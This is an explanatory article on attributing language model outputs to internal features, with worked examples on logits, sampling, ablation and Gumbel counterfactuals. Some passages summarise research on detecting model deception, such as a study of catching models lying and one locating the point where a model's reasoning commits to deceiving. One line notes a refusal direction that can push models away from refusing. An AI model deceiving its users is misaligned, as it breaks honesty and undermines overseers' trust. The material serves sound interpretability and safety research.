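# Unchosen candidate outputs and the attribution of language model behaviour to internal features

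## How a language model supports many outputs and produces one

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a simple rule then picks one. Several tokens often have a real chance of being picked. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside neural networks, try to explain why a model produced the token it did. They often do this by identifying features, which are patterns in the model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) that appear to stand for concepts such as "basketball" or "refusal". But features connected with the other likely tokens are active at the same step, so a researcher who finds one may credit it with an output it did not help produce.

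A candidate output is any token, answer or course of action to which the model assigns appreciable probability at a given point, though "appreciable" has no sharp threshold. An unchosen candidate is one that the model did not produce in the run under study. An attribution is a claim that a feature helped cause a stated behaviour. Judging an attribution requires some knowledge of how a model uses text to produce the next token.

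### From text to scores

The blog post *interpreting GPT* gives the sizes for the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The model's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. It converts each token of the input into a vector of 1,600 numbers and passes that vector through 48 layers, each of which returns another vector of the same size. It then converts the last vector into 50,257 scores, one for each token that could come next. This whole computation is called a forward pass. Today's models are far bigger, but those that share GPT-2's architecture, the transformer, follow the same steps.

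Each layer has two parts. An attention module brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running vector as the residual stream, a channel through which all the layers communicate and which does no processing of its own. The final vector h at a position is therefore a plain sum:

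h = x + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Here x is the vector for the input token, and each w is what one component wrote into the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that this information stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it, and they saw hints that a few neurons and attention heads delete information by writing the negative of what they read. So if an early layer writes something that favours a particular token, that contribution normally survives to the final layer, even when the model outputs a different token.

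The last step uses the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. To get the score of token A, the model takes the dot product of h with A's column, u(A). This score is the token's logit. The formulas in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) make the useful consequence easy to see. Since h is a sum, the logit is a sum too:

logit(A) = x·u(A) + w₁·u(A) + w₂·u(A) + … + wₙ·u(A)

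Each term is the amount that one component added to A's score, or took away from it. (Transformers also rescale the stream as they go, a step called layer normalisation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, explain that for a fixed input this mostly reweights the terms, so the decomposition survives.)

The same w₁ also has a dot product with B's column and with every other column. GPT-2 has 50,257 columns in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and that many vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another. So a component cannot, in general, raise one token's logit without changing others. The arithmetic also doesn't assign a contribution to any one token, since the contribution is a vector that has some effect on all of their logits.

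### From scores to one token

A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

| Token | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.574 |
| B | 1.5 | 4.482 | 0.348 |
| C | 0 | 1.000 | 0.078 |

The third column adds up to 12.871, so A's probability is 7.389 divided by 12.871, or 0.574. All three tokens count as candidate outputs here, although C barely qualifies.

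The forward pass ends with these probabilities, and a separate procedure called decoding then picks a token. Decoding has two basic forms. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest probability, so it returns A every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so over a hundred runs it would return A about 57 times, B about 35 times and C about 8 times.

Suppose a researcher samples twice from the same prompt and gets A the first time and B the second. The two forward passes up to that point were the same computation, so every feature was active to the same degree in both. The features at that step can explain why A had a probability of 0.574, but not why the sampler drew A in the first run and B in the second. The computations diverge only afterwards, when the chosen token is added to the text and the next forward pass starts from a different input.

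The evidence doesn't encourage the hope that a model computes its support for A and its support for B in separate places, which would let a researcher sort features by location. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's computational graph, at a given size, that best approximates the full model's output. In a variety of models, a small part made up mostly of early-layer nodes was enough to reconstruct the head of the distribution, the leading tokens as a group. The result leaves open whether, within that part, the nodes behind one token can be separated from those behind another. *interpreting GPT* reports a compatible result from GPT-2. Applying the model's final output step to its middle layers, a technique known as the logit lens, usually showed the model's eventual top token among the leading candidates well before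 the final layer, though not always in first place.

### What a feature is

A single neuron, which is one number in a network's activations, often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features in directions instead. A direction is a fixed vector in the same space as the activations, and its dot product with the activations measures how strongly it is present. A direction that is strongly present whenever the text concerns basketball and weakly present otherwise is a reasonable candidate for a basketball feature.

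This rests on two assumptions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a direction can represent a concept effectively, and the superposition hypothesis holds that a model encodes many more features than its activations have dimensions. Barez and colleagues treat both as unproven, and the first as an approximation that works in some settings and fails in others. If superposition does hold, the directions can't all be exactly at right angles, though they can be close. A measurement along one direction will then pick up a little of the features along neighbouring directions, so a reading that seems to show support for A may partly come from a feature connected with B.

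A researcher who already has a concept in mind can use labelled examples to look for its direction. One simple method takes the average activations over prompts that involve the concept and subtracts the average over prompts that don't. Another trains a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether the concept is present. In the standard example, refusal, researchers found a single direction in the residual stream that can push a model towards refusing a request or away from it. Barez and colleagues caution that such a result doesn't mean the direction is the model's whole representation of refusal, or the only way it comes to refuse.

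Sparse autoencoders find directions without a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that a researcher trains on the activations of the model under study. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a learned direction, and each z is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the z's. The penalty keeps most of them at zero. The list of features is deliberately longer than the vector. For the middle layers, Barez and colleagues give four to eight times the vector's length as standard, which would mean 6,400 to 12,800 features for a stream of 1,600 numbers. In versions that fix the number of active features directly, researchers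 commonly allow between 32 and 150 at a time.

Training produces features without labels. A person or an automated pipeline labels each feature by finding what the passages that activate it most have in common. The label therefore describes the inputs that activate the feature, which may not match the feature's effect on the output. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something causally relevant to its concept, but they warn that many of the features that sparse autoencoders extract may be non-causal or illusory. In everyday use, a feature is a direction in the activations, or a learned unit that writes along one, that people take to represent a concept. Calling something a feature in this looser sense doesn't imply that it has a causal role, so attributing an output to it requires separate evidence of causation.

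### What it means to attribute an output to a feature

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give one of the most explicit versions of such an attribution. They use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input, so each feature has an input side and an output side. They replace the model's MLPs with these features, add a correction for whatever the features fail to reconstruct, and hold the attention patterns and the rescaling fixed at their values for the given prompt. A feature's direct effect on a logit is then its activation multiplied by a weight that connects it to that logit. Together, these products form an attribution graph, with features as nodes and their effects as edges.

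In one of their cases, an 18-layer research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at a probability of 65%, which leaves 35% for everything else. The graph has two main paths. On one, the words "plays" and "sport" activate features that the researchers label "say a sport", which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. On the other, features for Michael Jordan activate features related to basketball, which raise the basketball logit and lower the football logit. The "say a sport" features therefore contributed to the output "basketball", but they also supported "football", which nobody could tell just from seeing that they were active.

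The products describe a replacement for the model, which can be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the full replacement without corrections, its top token agreed with the original model's on only about half of a set of test prompts. The version corrected for a single prompt matches the original's output exactly by construction, but it may still use a different mechanism. They therefore changed the features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as the graph predicted. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the basketball logit and a comparatively small effect on the other group, which supports the idea of two parallel paths. Across their prompts, the results broadly agreed with the predictions, with some deviations.

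A graph of this kind can include unchosen candidates among its outputs. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), which uses the same technique, the output nodes correspond to the logits of candidate next tokens. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until they cover 0.95 of the probability or there are ten of them. In the constructed case, A and B together reach only 0.922, so this rule also includes C. The graph would then trace back from three outputs, two of which the model never gave, and a feature could appear in it only because of its effect on B. A reader could see this by following the feature's edges, but not from a list of the active features.

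Most attributions start from something much closer to the list of candidate outputs. A researcher runs a probe or a sparse autoencoder on the activations, finds a strong feature with a suggestive label, and connects it with what the model did. Ma and Rui show in *Where's the Plan?* that such a finding may not identify a cause. They studied models completing rhyming couplets and asked whether the activations at the end of the first line already carry information about the coming rhyme. A linear probe could read this information in three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. But when they replaced activations in one run with activations from another, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on the information causally. They found no sign that the other models were using it at that point.

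Their experiment concerns a rhyme that lies some words ahead, while the constructed case has all its candidates at a single step, where the causes of one candidate can be more directly confused with those of another. Whatever raised B's logit to 1.5 was active during the forward pass, wrote to the same residual stream as everything else, and was still visible there when the decoding rule returned A. Some of it may also have raised A's logit, some may have lowered it, and some may have had no effect on it. So when a feature is active and the model produces A, we still have to determine whether the feature contributed to A or to B.

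## Stating the claim: four ways a feature tied to an unchosen output can relate to the chosen one

The prompt causes both the output and every activation in a run, so a feature and an output can occur together without either causing the other. Epidemiologists call this confounding, although *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) reports that "confounder" never had an agreed formal definition in the literature. According to UC Davis' *Confounding*, a chapter of course notes on a textbook by Hernán and Robins, a variable confounds the effect of a treatment on an outcome if it causes the treatment or shares a cause with it, causes the outcome or shares a cause with it, and isn't affected by the treatment.

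In a language model, the treatment is the feature's activation, the outcome is the token, and the confounder is the preceding text. The text determines both the activation and the logits, and it affects the logits mostly by routes that don't pass through the feature. Nothing that happens at this step can change the text, because it is already there. These conditions hold for practically any feature and any output, so a comparison across prompts is confounded.

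In the example about Michael Jordan's sport, a baseball feature might well be active whenever a prompt mentions him, because he also played minor-league baseball. The model would usually write "basketball", so across many prompts the feature would predict that output even if it added nothing to the token's logit. From a single run, a researcher learns only that the feature was active and the model wrote "basketball", which isn't enough to establish even a correlation.

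This is easy to confuse with misreading a feature's meaning. Suppose the feature labelled "baseball" really responds to American team sports in general, and does raise the logit of "basketball". The attribution is then correct, but the label is wrong. Removing the feature won't reveal the error, because the logit falls as expected, and the researcher concludes that a representation of baseball helped raise it.

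Another possibility is that the unchosen candidate has a real causal role. A feature can belong to B and still change how likely A is, so showing that it belongs to B doesn't refute the claim that it affected A. Confounding in the strict sense covers only cases where the context produces both the feature and the output, and the feature does not contribute to the output.

### The four relations

A *by-product* is a feature that is tied to an unchosen candidate and has no effect on the chosen output. This is the purely confounded case, and the baseball feature would be an example if no later layer used it. A later layer may also delete what such a feature wrote. Most of Ma and Rui's rhyming models come close to this case, since they showed no sign of using the readable rhyme information at that point.

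A *rival* is a feature that supports an unchosen candidate and makes the chosen output less likely. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for the Jordan prompt, the basketball features lowered the football logit, so they would have been rivals if the sampler had drawn "football" instead.

A feature gives *shared support* when it raises the chosen output and the unchosen candidates above all other outputs. The "say a sport" features in the same graph did this for basketball, football and other sports.

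An *intermediate step* is a concept that the model uses to compute its output. The concept's name may also be a candidate output, as "Texas" might be when someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A researcher who finds a Texas feature in this case can easily mistake it for a wrong answer that the model did not choose.

The table below illustrates these relations numerically, using the earlier constructed case with logits of 2.0 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C. Each row shows the result of subtracting one hypothetical feature's contributions to the logits of A and B, assuming that nothing else in the model changes in response.

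| Relation | Feature adds to A, B | A's logit after removal (was 2.0) | A's probability (was 0.574) | A minus B (was 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By-product | 0, 0 | 2.0, unchanged | 0.574, unchanged | 0.5, unchanged |
| Rival | −0.5, +1 | 2.5, up | 0.821, up | 2.0, up |
| Shared support | +1, +1 | 1.0, down | 0.506, down | 0.5, unchanged |
| Intermediate step | +1, 0 | 1.0, down | 0.331, down | −0.5, down |

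With shared support, A's probability falls only a little, because B's also falls and only C's rises. The last row would look the same for any feature that favours A, whether or not the model passes through it on the way to something else. An intermediate step differs in how it acts, which these three numbers don't measure.

Some features fit two rows. If a feature adds 1 to B's logit and nothing to A's, removing it leaves A's logit at 2.0, as removing a by-product would. But it also lowers B's logit to 0.5, which raises A's probability to 0.736 and the logit difference to 1.5, as removing a rival would. The softmax makes the probabilities of all tokens sum to 1, so raising B's logit alone always lowers A's probability.

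A feature that adds 1 to A and 3 to B is harder to classify. The Texas feature could have this profile if it helped the model towards "Austin" and also made "Texas" a likely answer. Removing it lowers A's logit to 1.0, which makes it look like shared support or an intermediate step. But removing it also lowers B's logit to −1.5, so A's probability rises to 0.690 and the logit difference to 2.5, which makes it look like a rival. Both descriptions are correct, because the feature raises A's logit and makes A less likely. The claim that it "contributed to A" is therefore neither true nor false until the researcher says which quantity it is about.

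### What the draw adds

All three columns describe the model before the sampler picks a token, when its features can explain the probabilities but not which token is drawn. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) applies this to experiments that try to catch language models lying. It introduces the term *deferred commitment* for the error of treating a model's later report of a choice as evidence that it had already made the choice.

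His example is a guessing game. The user tells the model to secretly choose a number between 1 and 10 and to reply only "DONE". After some further questions, the user asks which number it chose, and the model answers 7. Suppose we run the game many times, using greedy decoding up to that last question and sampling only the final answer. The answers may include any of the ten numbers, but the text and activations are identical in every run until the final answer. So nothing present when the model wrote "DONE" can distinguish a run that ends in 7 from one that ends in 3.

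Shkolnikov tested a version with ten numbered options on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When he only told the models to choose secretly, their later answers were spread across the ten options. When the prompt stated which option was the secret choice, that option received about 99.9% of the answer probability. When he let the sampler pick an option and put the result into the text that followed, the models' later preference matched it in about 99% of branches. So the models could retain a choice once the text contained one.

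A feature for option 8 found in the activations at "DONE" therefore can't be the choice of 8 in a run that later ends in 8, because it was just as active in the runs that ended in 3. It might still explain why 8 is a likely answer in general. The argument is weaker under greedy decoding, because all the runs then give the same answer and there is no variation to explain. Shkolnikov replies that the last question changes the model's state before it answers. This shows that the answer doesn't prove an earlier choice, but it doesn't rule one out.

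A draw can also go against the model's ranking. In another of his experiments, the models read an equipment log and answered yes-or-no questions about counts in it, and he measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before sampling. In the states where the sampling rule allowed the false answer to be drawn, about one sampled answer in five was false, even though the models mostly ranked the true one higher. That rate covers only 123 of 480 states for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. When the lower-ranked false answer is drawn, a feature that favoured it explains why it had some chance, but no feature explains why it was drawn instead of the true one.

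Over a longer output, features can differ between runs because the tokens drawn earlier become part of the text. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, use repeated sampling to find the sentence in a model's written reasoning at which it becomes committed to deceiving. Researchers can legitimately look for such a commitment in the activations, provided they look at positions after the tokens that created it.

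### Holding the noise fixed

It still makes sense to ask whether a single run would have produced the same token without the feature. Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions separates this question from the ones above. Reading activations yields associations. Removing a feature and sampling again is an intervention, from which the researcher learns how the probabilities change. The question about a single run is counterfactual, because it concerns what would have happened in that same run with the same sampling randomness.

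Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, make "the same luck" precise with a device called the Gumbel-max trick. It replaces the sampler with the following rule:

output = the token with the largest value of (logit + noise)

The noise is a separate random number for each token, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is exp(−exp(−x)). With this noise, the rule picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. All the randomness is in the noise, so once the noise is fixed, the logits determine the output. A researcher can change the logits, keep the same noise, and see which token the rule picks.

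For example, the feature that adds 1 to A's logit and 3 to B's raises them from 1.0 and −1.5 to 2.0 and 1.5. C's logit stays at 0.

| Noise for A, B, C | Totals with the feature | Output | Totals without it | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9, −0.2 | 2.1, 2.4, −0.2 | B | 1.1, −0.6, −0.2 | A |
| 0.9, 0.1, −0.2 | 2.9, 1.6, −0.2 | A | 1.9, −1.4, −0.2 | A |
| 0.1, −0.5, 1.3 | 2.1, 1.0, 1.3 | A | 1.1, −2.0, 1.3 | C |

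The activations are the same in all three runs. In the first, the model would have produced B instead of A without the feature. In the second, it would have produced A anyway. In the third, it would have produced C without the feature, so the feature helped bring about A, but not by preventing B.

The Gumbel distribution lets us calculate the frequency of each case exactly. A's lead over each competitor depends on whether the feature is present, and A wins both with and without the feature whenever it would win with the smaller lead over each. Those smaller leads are 0.5 over B and 1 over C, so the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−0.5 + e^−1), or 0.506. The same reasoning gives the other frequencies, shown here per thousand runs.

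| Output with the feature | A without it | B without it | C without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 506 | 0 | 68 |
| B | 183 | 57 | 108 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 78 |

The feature mattered to the token in 68 of the 574 runs that produced A, and it kept A from appearing in another 183 runs. The zeros reflect counterfactual stability, which means that an output can change only to one whose probability the intervention multiplied by a larger factor. Removing the feature multiplies A's probability by 1.2, B's by 0.16 and C's by 3.3, so a run can move from B to A or from A to C, but not from A to B or from C to A.

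Usually nobody has recorded the noise, so Ravfogel and colleagues infer it from the text. For each token in an observed output, their algorithm draws a winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits (2.555 in the constructed case). It then draws totals for all the other tokens, with none allowed to exceed the winner's, and subtracts the logits to recover the noise. This yields a distribution over noise values that could have produced the text, so the answer for a single observed run is again a probability. For a run that produced A, the probability that the model would have produced something else without the feature is 68 in 574, or about 12%.

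The calculation depends on an assumption about the sampler that can't be confirmed from the model's probabilities. A different sampler lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and draws a point on it. If the order is A, B, C, then A's stretch runs from 0 to 0.574 with the feature and from 0 to 0.690 without it, so no run that produced A would have changed. If the order is C, A, B, then 176 runs in a thousand would have changed from A to C. So with the same probabilities, the number of runs in a thousand in which the feature mattered to A can be 0, 68 or 176, depending on the sampler. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They prefer the Gumbel-max rule because it doesn't depend on an arbitrary ordering, and they show that no other noise fits if the model is assumed to add independent noise from a single distribution to each logit and take the maximum. They concede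 that other stable mechanisms exist. Someone who runs the model can save the sampler's random numbers and get a definite answer for that software, but the answer will depend partly on how the software samples.

Fixing the noise is useful for showing what an intervention changes besides its target. Ravfogel and colleagues took the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, let a model continue them, and regenerated each continuation with the same noise after modifying the model. One modification, using an editing method called MEMIT, was meant to make the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. It should have left text about other subjects unchanged, but the new continuations differed from the originals by 10 to 15% in normalised edit distance, even though MEMIT was the most precise method they tried. Small differences build up because every changed token alters the context for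 the next one. On 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions moved it to Rome, and the new versions often changed other details too. They didn't test ablating a single feature, which may or may not have fewer side effects.

### What an intervention can establish

Intervening on a feature removes confounding in the strict sense. The UC Davis notes explain that randomised experiments avoid confounding because the experimenter assigns the treatment independently of everything that came before, so the difference between the groups equals the treatment's average effect. An ablation is cleaner still, because the researcher runs the same prompt twice and sets the feature's activation by hand in one of the runs. Any difference between the runs, such as a fall of 1 in A's logit, is therefore caused by the intervention and not by the prompt.

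Whether the intervention removed only the feature and whether the feature's label is accurate are separate questions. An unchanged output is the result most likely to mislead. According to the table, a by-product gives this result, but Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes two situations in which a real cause gives it too.

One possible relation is overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if either throw is removed, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) says that overdetermining causes, in standard usage, contribute to an effect without being necessary for it. This could happen in a network when a unit's response levels off. Suppose a unit adds up its inputs to a maximum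 of 1, and two features each supply 1. Removing either feature leaves the unit at 1, but removing both takes it to 0. A researcher who ablates features one at a time would dismiss both as by-products.

How often this happens is unclear. Mueller says that redundancy is common in trained networks but that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He notes that contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. This fits the last step of a transformer, where a logit is a sum and each feature that writes directly to it changes its value. But a researcher who looks only at the output token can miss these effects. Suppose A's logit exceeds B's by 3, and two features each contribute 2 to that lead. Removing either feature leaves A ahead by 1, so greedy decoding still returns A. Removing both puts B ahead by 1. The overdetermination in this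 case comes from measuring the token instead of the logits.

The other situation is pre-emption, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise. Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Researchers have found such backups in language models. These "backup heads" are attention heads that take over a task when the heads that normally perform it are ablated. Mueller expects a simple ablation to find the first cause and overlook the backup. That seems right only if the backup compensates incompletely. If it compensated fully, ablating the first cause would leave the output unchanged, so the first cause would look like a by-product too.

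A related difficulty is that a feature can strongly affect a later feature that strongly affects A, and still have almost no effect on A itself. Mueller borrows an example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. His case study looks at how Pythia 70M, a small model, continues numbered lists. Earlier work had measured effects on the difference between the logits of two possible next tokens, and found a feature for "the next item in a sequence" but not what produced it. Mueller instead measured effects on that feature's activation, and found a chain leading up to it, from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. An attribution that considers only the final logits can miss such steps.

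Testing every combination of features would catch redundant causes, but there are far too many combinations. Mueller recommends using more varied prompts, searching over sets of components, and intervening in both directions, by removing a feature where it is active and adding it where it is not. Adding a feature helps with overdetermination. In a prompt where neither of the two redundant features is active, switching on either one takes the unit from 0 to 1, which no by-product would do. But this doesn't settle cases of pre-emption, because it shows only that a feature can produce A, and a backup that played no part in the original run would pass the same test.

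## Choosing what to measure: logit, probability or a contrast with a named alternative

To measure how removing a feature affects an output A, researchers commonly compare one of three quantities before and after the removal: the logit of A; log p(A), the natural logarithm of A's probability; or the logit difference, which is A's logit minus the logit of one named alternative, the foil. A feature can increase one of these measures and decrease another, so the choice of measure can reverse an attribution.

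The logit difference between tokens A and B equals the logarithm of p(A)/p(B), because the softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same sum. In the constructed case, where the logits are 2.0 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C, the difference is 0.5, which is the logarithm of 0.574/0.348. It describes only the odds between A and B and gives no information about C's probability.

### What the log-probability includes

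Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives:

log p(A) = logit(A) − log(e^logit(A) + e^logit(B) + …)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. To find the directions in the final vector h that raise log p(A), we differentiate with respect to h. A's logit is h·u(A), so the first part gives u(A). In the second part, each token k contributes its own vector u(k), multiplied by e^logit(k) and divided by the sum. That fraction is p(k), so the result is:

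gradient of log p(A) = u(A) − [p(A)u(A) + p(B)u(B) + …]

The bracket holds the probability-weighted mean of all the tokens' unembedding vectors. In the constructed case, the gradient comes to 0.426u(A) − 0.348u(B) − 0.078u(C), which we can rearrange as follows:

0.348[u(A) − u(B)] + 0.078[u(A) − u(C)]

Explaining log p(A) therefore means explaining A against every unchosen token at once, with more weight on the likelier ones, even if the researcher never names any of them. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) makes the same point about image classifiers, where back-propagating from a class's probability gives a weighted contrast with the other classes, unlike back-propagating from its logit. The reviewers also noticed that the original paper's evaluation was circular. It scored explanations by their effect on the class's probability, so an explanation computed from that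 probability was bound to do well.

The table applies the measures to three hypothetical features. Each entry is the value with the feature present minus the value after its removal.

| Measure | Feature adds 1.5 to B only | Feature adds 1 to A and 3 to B | Feature adds 1 to every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| p(A) | −0.213 | −0.116 | 0 |
| log p(A) | −0.315 | −0.183 | 0 |
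| A minus B | −1.5 | −2 | 0 |
| A minus C | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Removing the feature that adds 1.5 to B's logit raises p(A) from 0.574 to 0.787, although A's logit stays at 2.0. Someone who measures only A's logit would conclude that the feature had no effect on A.

The feature in the earlier example adds 1 to A's logit but makes A less likely, because it adds 3 to B's. The logit difference doesn't settle whether to describe the feature as promoting or suppressing A, because the feature changes that difference by −2 when the foil is B and by +1 when the foil is C.

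The values for log p(A) in the table are exact. The gradient alone would give −0.52 for the B-only feature and −0.62 for the mixed one. The gradient overstates B's importance because it uses B's current probability of 0.348, and removing the B-only feature lowers that to 0.107. Integrated Gradients, a common attribution method, reduces this kind of error by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one.

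The choice between logit, log-probability and probability can change which prompt tokens rank as most important in a real model. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) used Integrated Gradients to rank the prompt tokens behind the answers of OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, to 120 factual questions. Each answer had three rankings, based on the logit, log-probability and probability of the same output token. The rank correlations were 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. On average, pairs of rankings shared 43 to 60% of their top five prompt tokens.

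The lowest figure is surprising, since probability and log-probability always rise and fall together. At any single point their gradients differ only by the factor p(A), which can't change a ranking. But p(A) changes along the Integrated Gradients path, so the two measures weight parts of the path differently. Some of the disagreement may also be approximation error, since in a separate test on the same model the method's scores typically failed to account for about half of the change in the logit. Nguyen ranked input tokens, so his correlations are only indirect evidence about internal features.

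### Direct logit attribution

The logit of A is a sum of terms such as w₁·u(A), one for each component that wrote to the residual stream. Direct logit attribution treats each term as that component's contribution to A. The method is popular because it needs only one forward pass and no intervention.

The last column of the table shows a problem with using the logit alone. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels in the softmax, so only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. A component that directly contributes +1 to A's logit may have added 1 to the logits of all 50,257 tokens, which would have no effect on the output.

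This ambiguity affects real measurements. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports a raw logit of about −100 for a target token in GPT-2. Some attribution methods assign credits that sum exactly to the number they start from, so on GPT-2 they explain an arbitrary offset.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an image classifier altered to cause the problem. The altered classifier adds the same quantity, computed from the activations at a single position in a late layer, to every class's score. The alteration left the probabilities unchanged for every image but changed the heatmaps that Grad-CAM, a method for locating the image regions behind a classification, produced from the raw scores. Heatmaps produced from the probabilities didn't change.

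The usual remedy is to subtract the average logit over the vocabulary. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on the attribution method DeepLIFT, made the equivalent adjustment to a network's output weights, so that a unit contributing equally to all classes would score zero. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), which study how models compensate for ablated components, both subtract the average logit.

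Centring removes the constant but doesn't compare A with its actual competitors, because the average gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight. Suppose the feature that adds 1 to A's logit and 3 to B's leaves every other logit unchanged, in a model with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The feature raises the average logit by 4/50,257, or about 0.00008, so its centred contribution to A is still +1.000 to three decimal places, even though it makes A less likely.

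Direct logit attribution also leaves out any effect a component has through later layers. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the researchers steered a model's activations towards a concept, measured how often the model detected this, and ranked the model's features by their direct contribution to the answer "Yes". Ablating the 200 features that most promoted "Yes" made no meaningful difference to the detection rate, while ablating fewer than 200 features with negative direct contributions cut it from 39.5% to 10.1%. Several of the features that promoted "Yes" responded to interjections and other emphatic turns in informal text. Steering activated them and they directly promoted "Yes", but they don't appear to have driven the decision.

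### Explaining A rather than B

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, introduced the use of a foil, a named alternative to the model's output, in explaining language models. In their example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary methods usually attribute this mostly to "from", the word just before the prediction. That word helps explain why the model produced a verb ending in "-ing", but it would equally help explain "crying" or "walking". Their explanation of why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" pointed to "dog". With "walking" as the foil, it pointed to "stop".

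They adapted three existing methods by replacing the score of the chosen token with a difference between two scores. The simplest one erases an input token i and measures what happens to the model's output q for each candidate:

score of i = [q(A) − q(A, without i)] − [q(B) − q(B, without i)]

A positive score means that token i favours A over B. The other two methods take the gradient of q(A) − q(B) with respect to the input.

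To test these explanations, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the relevant word is the plural "teenagers", which makes "themselves" correct and "herself" wrong. They wrote rules to find the relevant word automatically for five grammatical phenomena, then checked how highly each method ranked it. On GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, the contrastive versions ranked the relevant word higher overall, and some of the ordinary versions did no better than random scores. For most methods, the contrastive version's advantage grew with the distance between the relevant word and the prediction.

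They also tested whether the explanations helped people predict GPT-2's output. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a text and two possible next words, and chose the word they thought the model had rated more likely. The students made 4,000 such choices, with different kinds of explanation or none. In half of the examples, the model had rated the wrong word more likely.

| Explanation shown | Correct predictions | Correct when the model was wrong | Participants found it useful |
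|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input, ordinary | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig report statistically significant gains in accuracy, but of only about 1.5 percentage points. When the model was wrong, participants did little better than guessing, whichever explanation they saw. They were also choosing between the same two words that the contrastive explanations compared, which gave those explanations an advantage. The study therefore shows that contrastive explanations suit contrastive questions, but not whether they are faithful to the model's computation. It also concerns words in the input, not features.

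*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* applies the idea to the model's internals. Its method, ALTI-Logit, calculates how much each layer's attention adds to a logit from each position in the text, then traces those amounts back to the input words. The tracing is necessary because the vector at a position soon contains information from several words. If two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit, and "upon" accounts for half of the vector at the first and a quarter of the vector at the second, then "upon" receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. The contrastive version does this for both candidates and subtracts one result from the other.

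Ferrando and colleagues, who developed ALTI-Logit, tested it on BLiMP and two other datasets. It matched the grammatical evidence more closely than gradient and erasure methods did, especially when the evidence was far from the prediction. In one case, GPT-2 had to choose between "has" and "have" after a long subject. ALTI-Logit identified "report", the noun that determines the verb's form, while the gradient and erasure methods identified other words and their results differed from one another. The test assumes that the model uses the same evidence as a grammarian, which it may not. Ferrando and colleagues therefore excluded sentences like "Many people have", where the model could use either "many" or "people".

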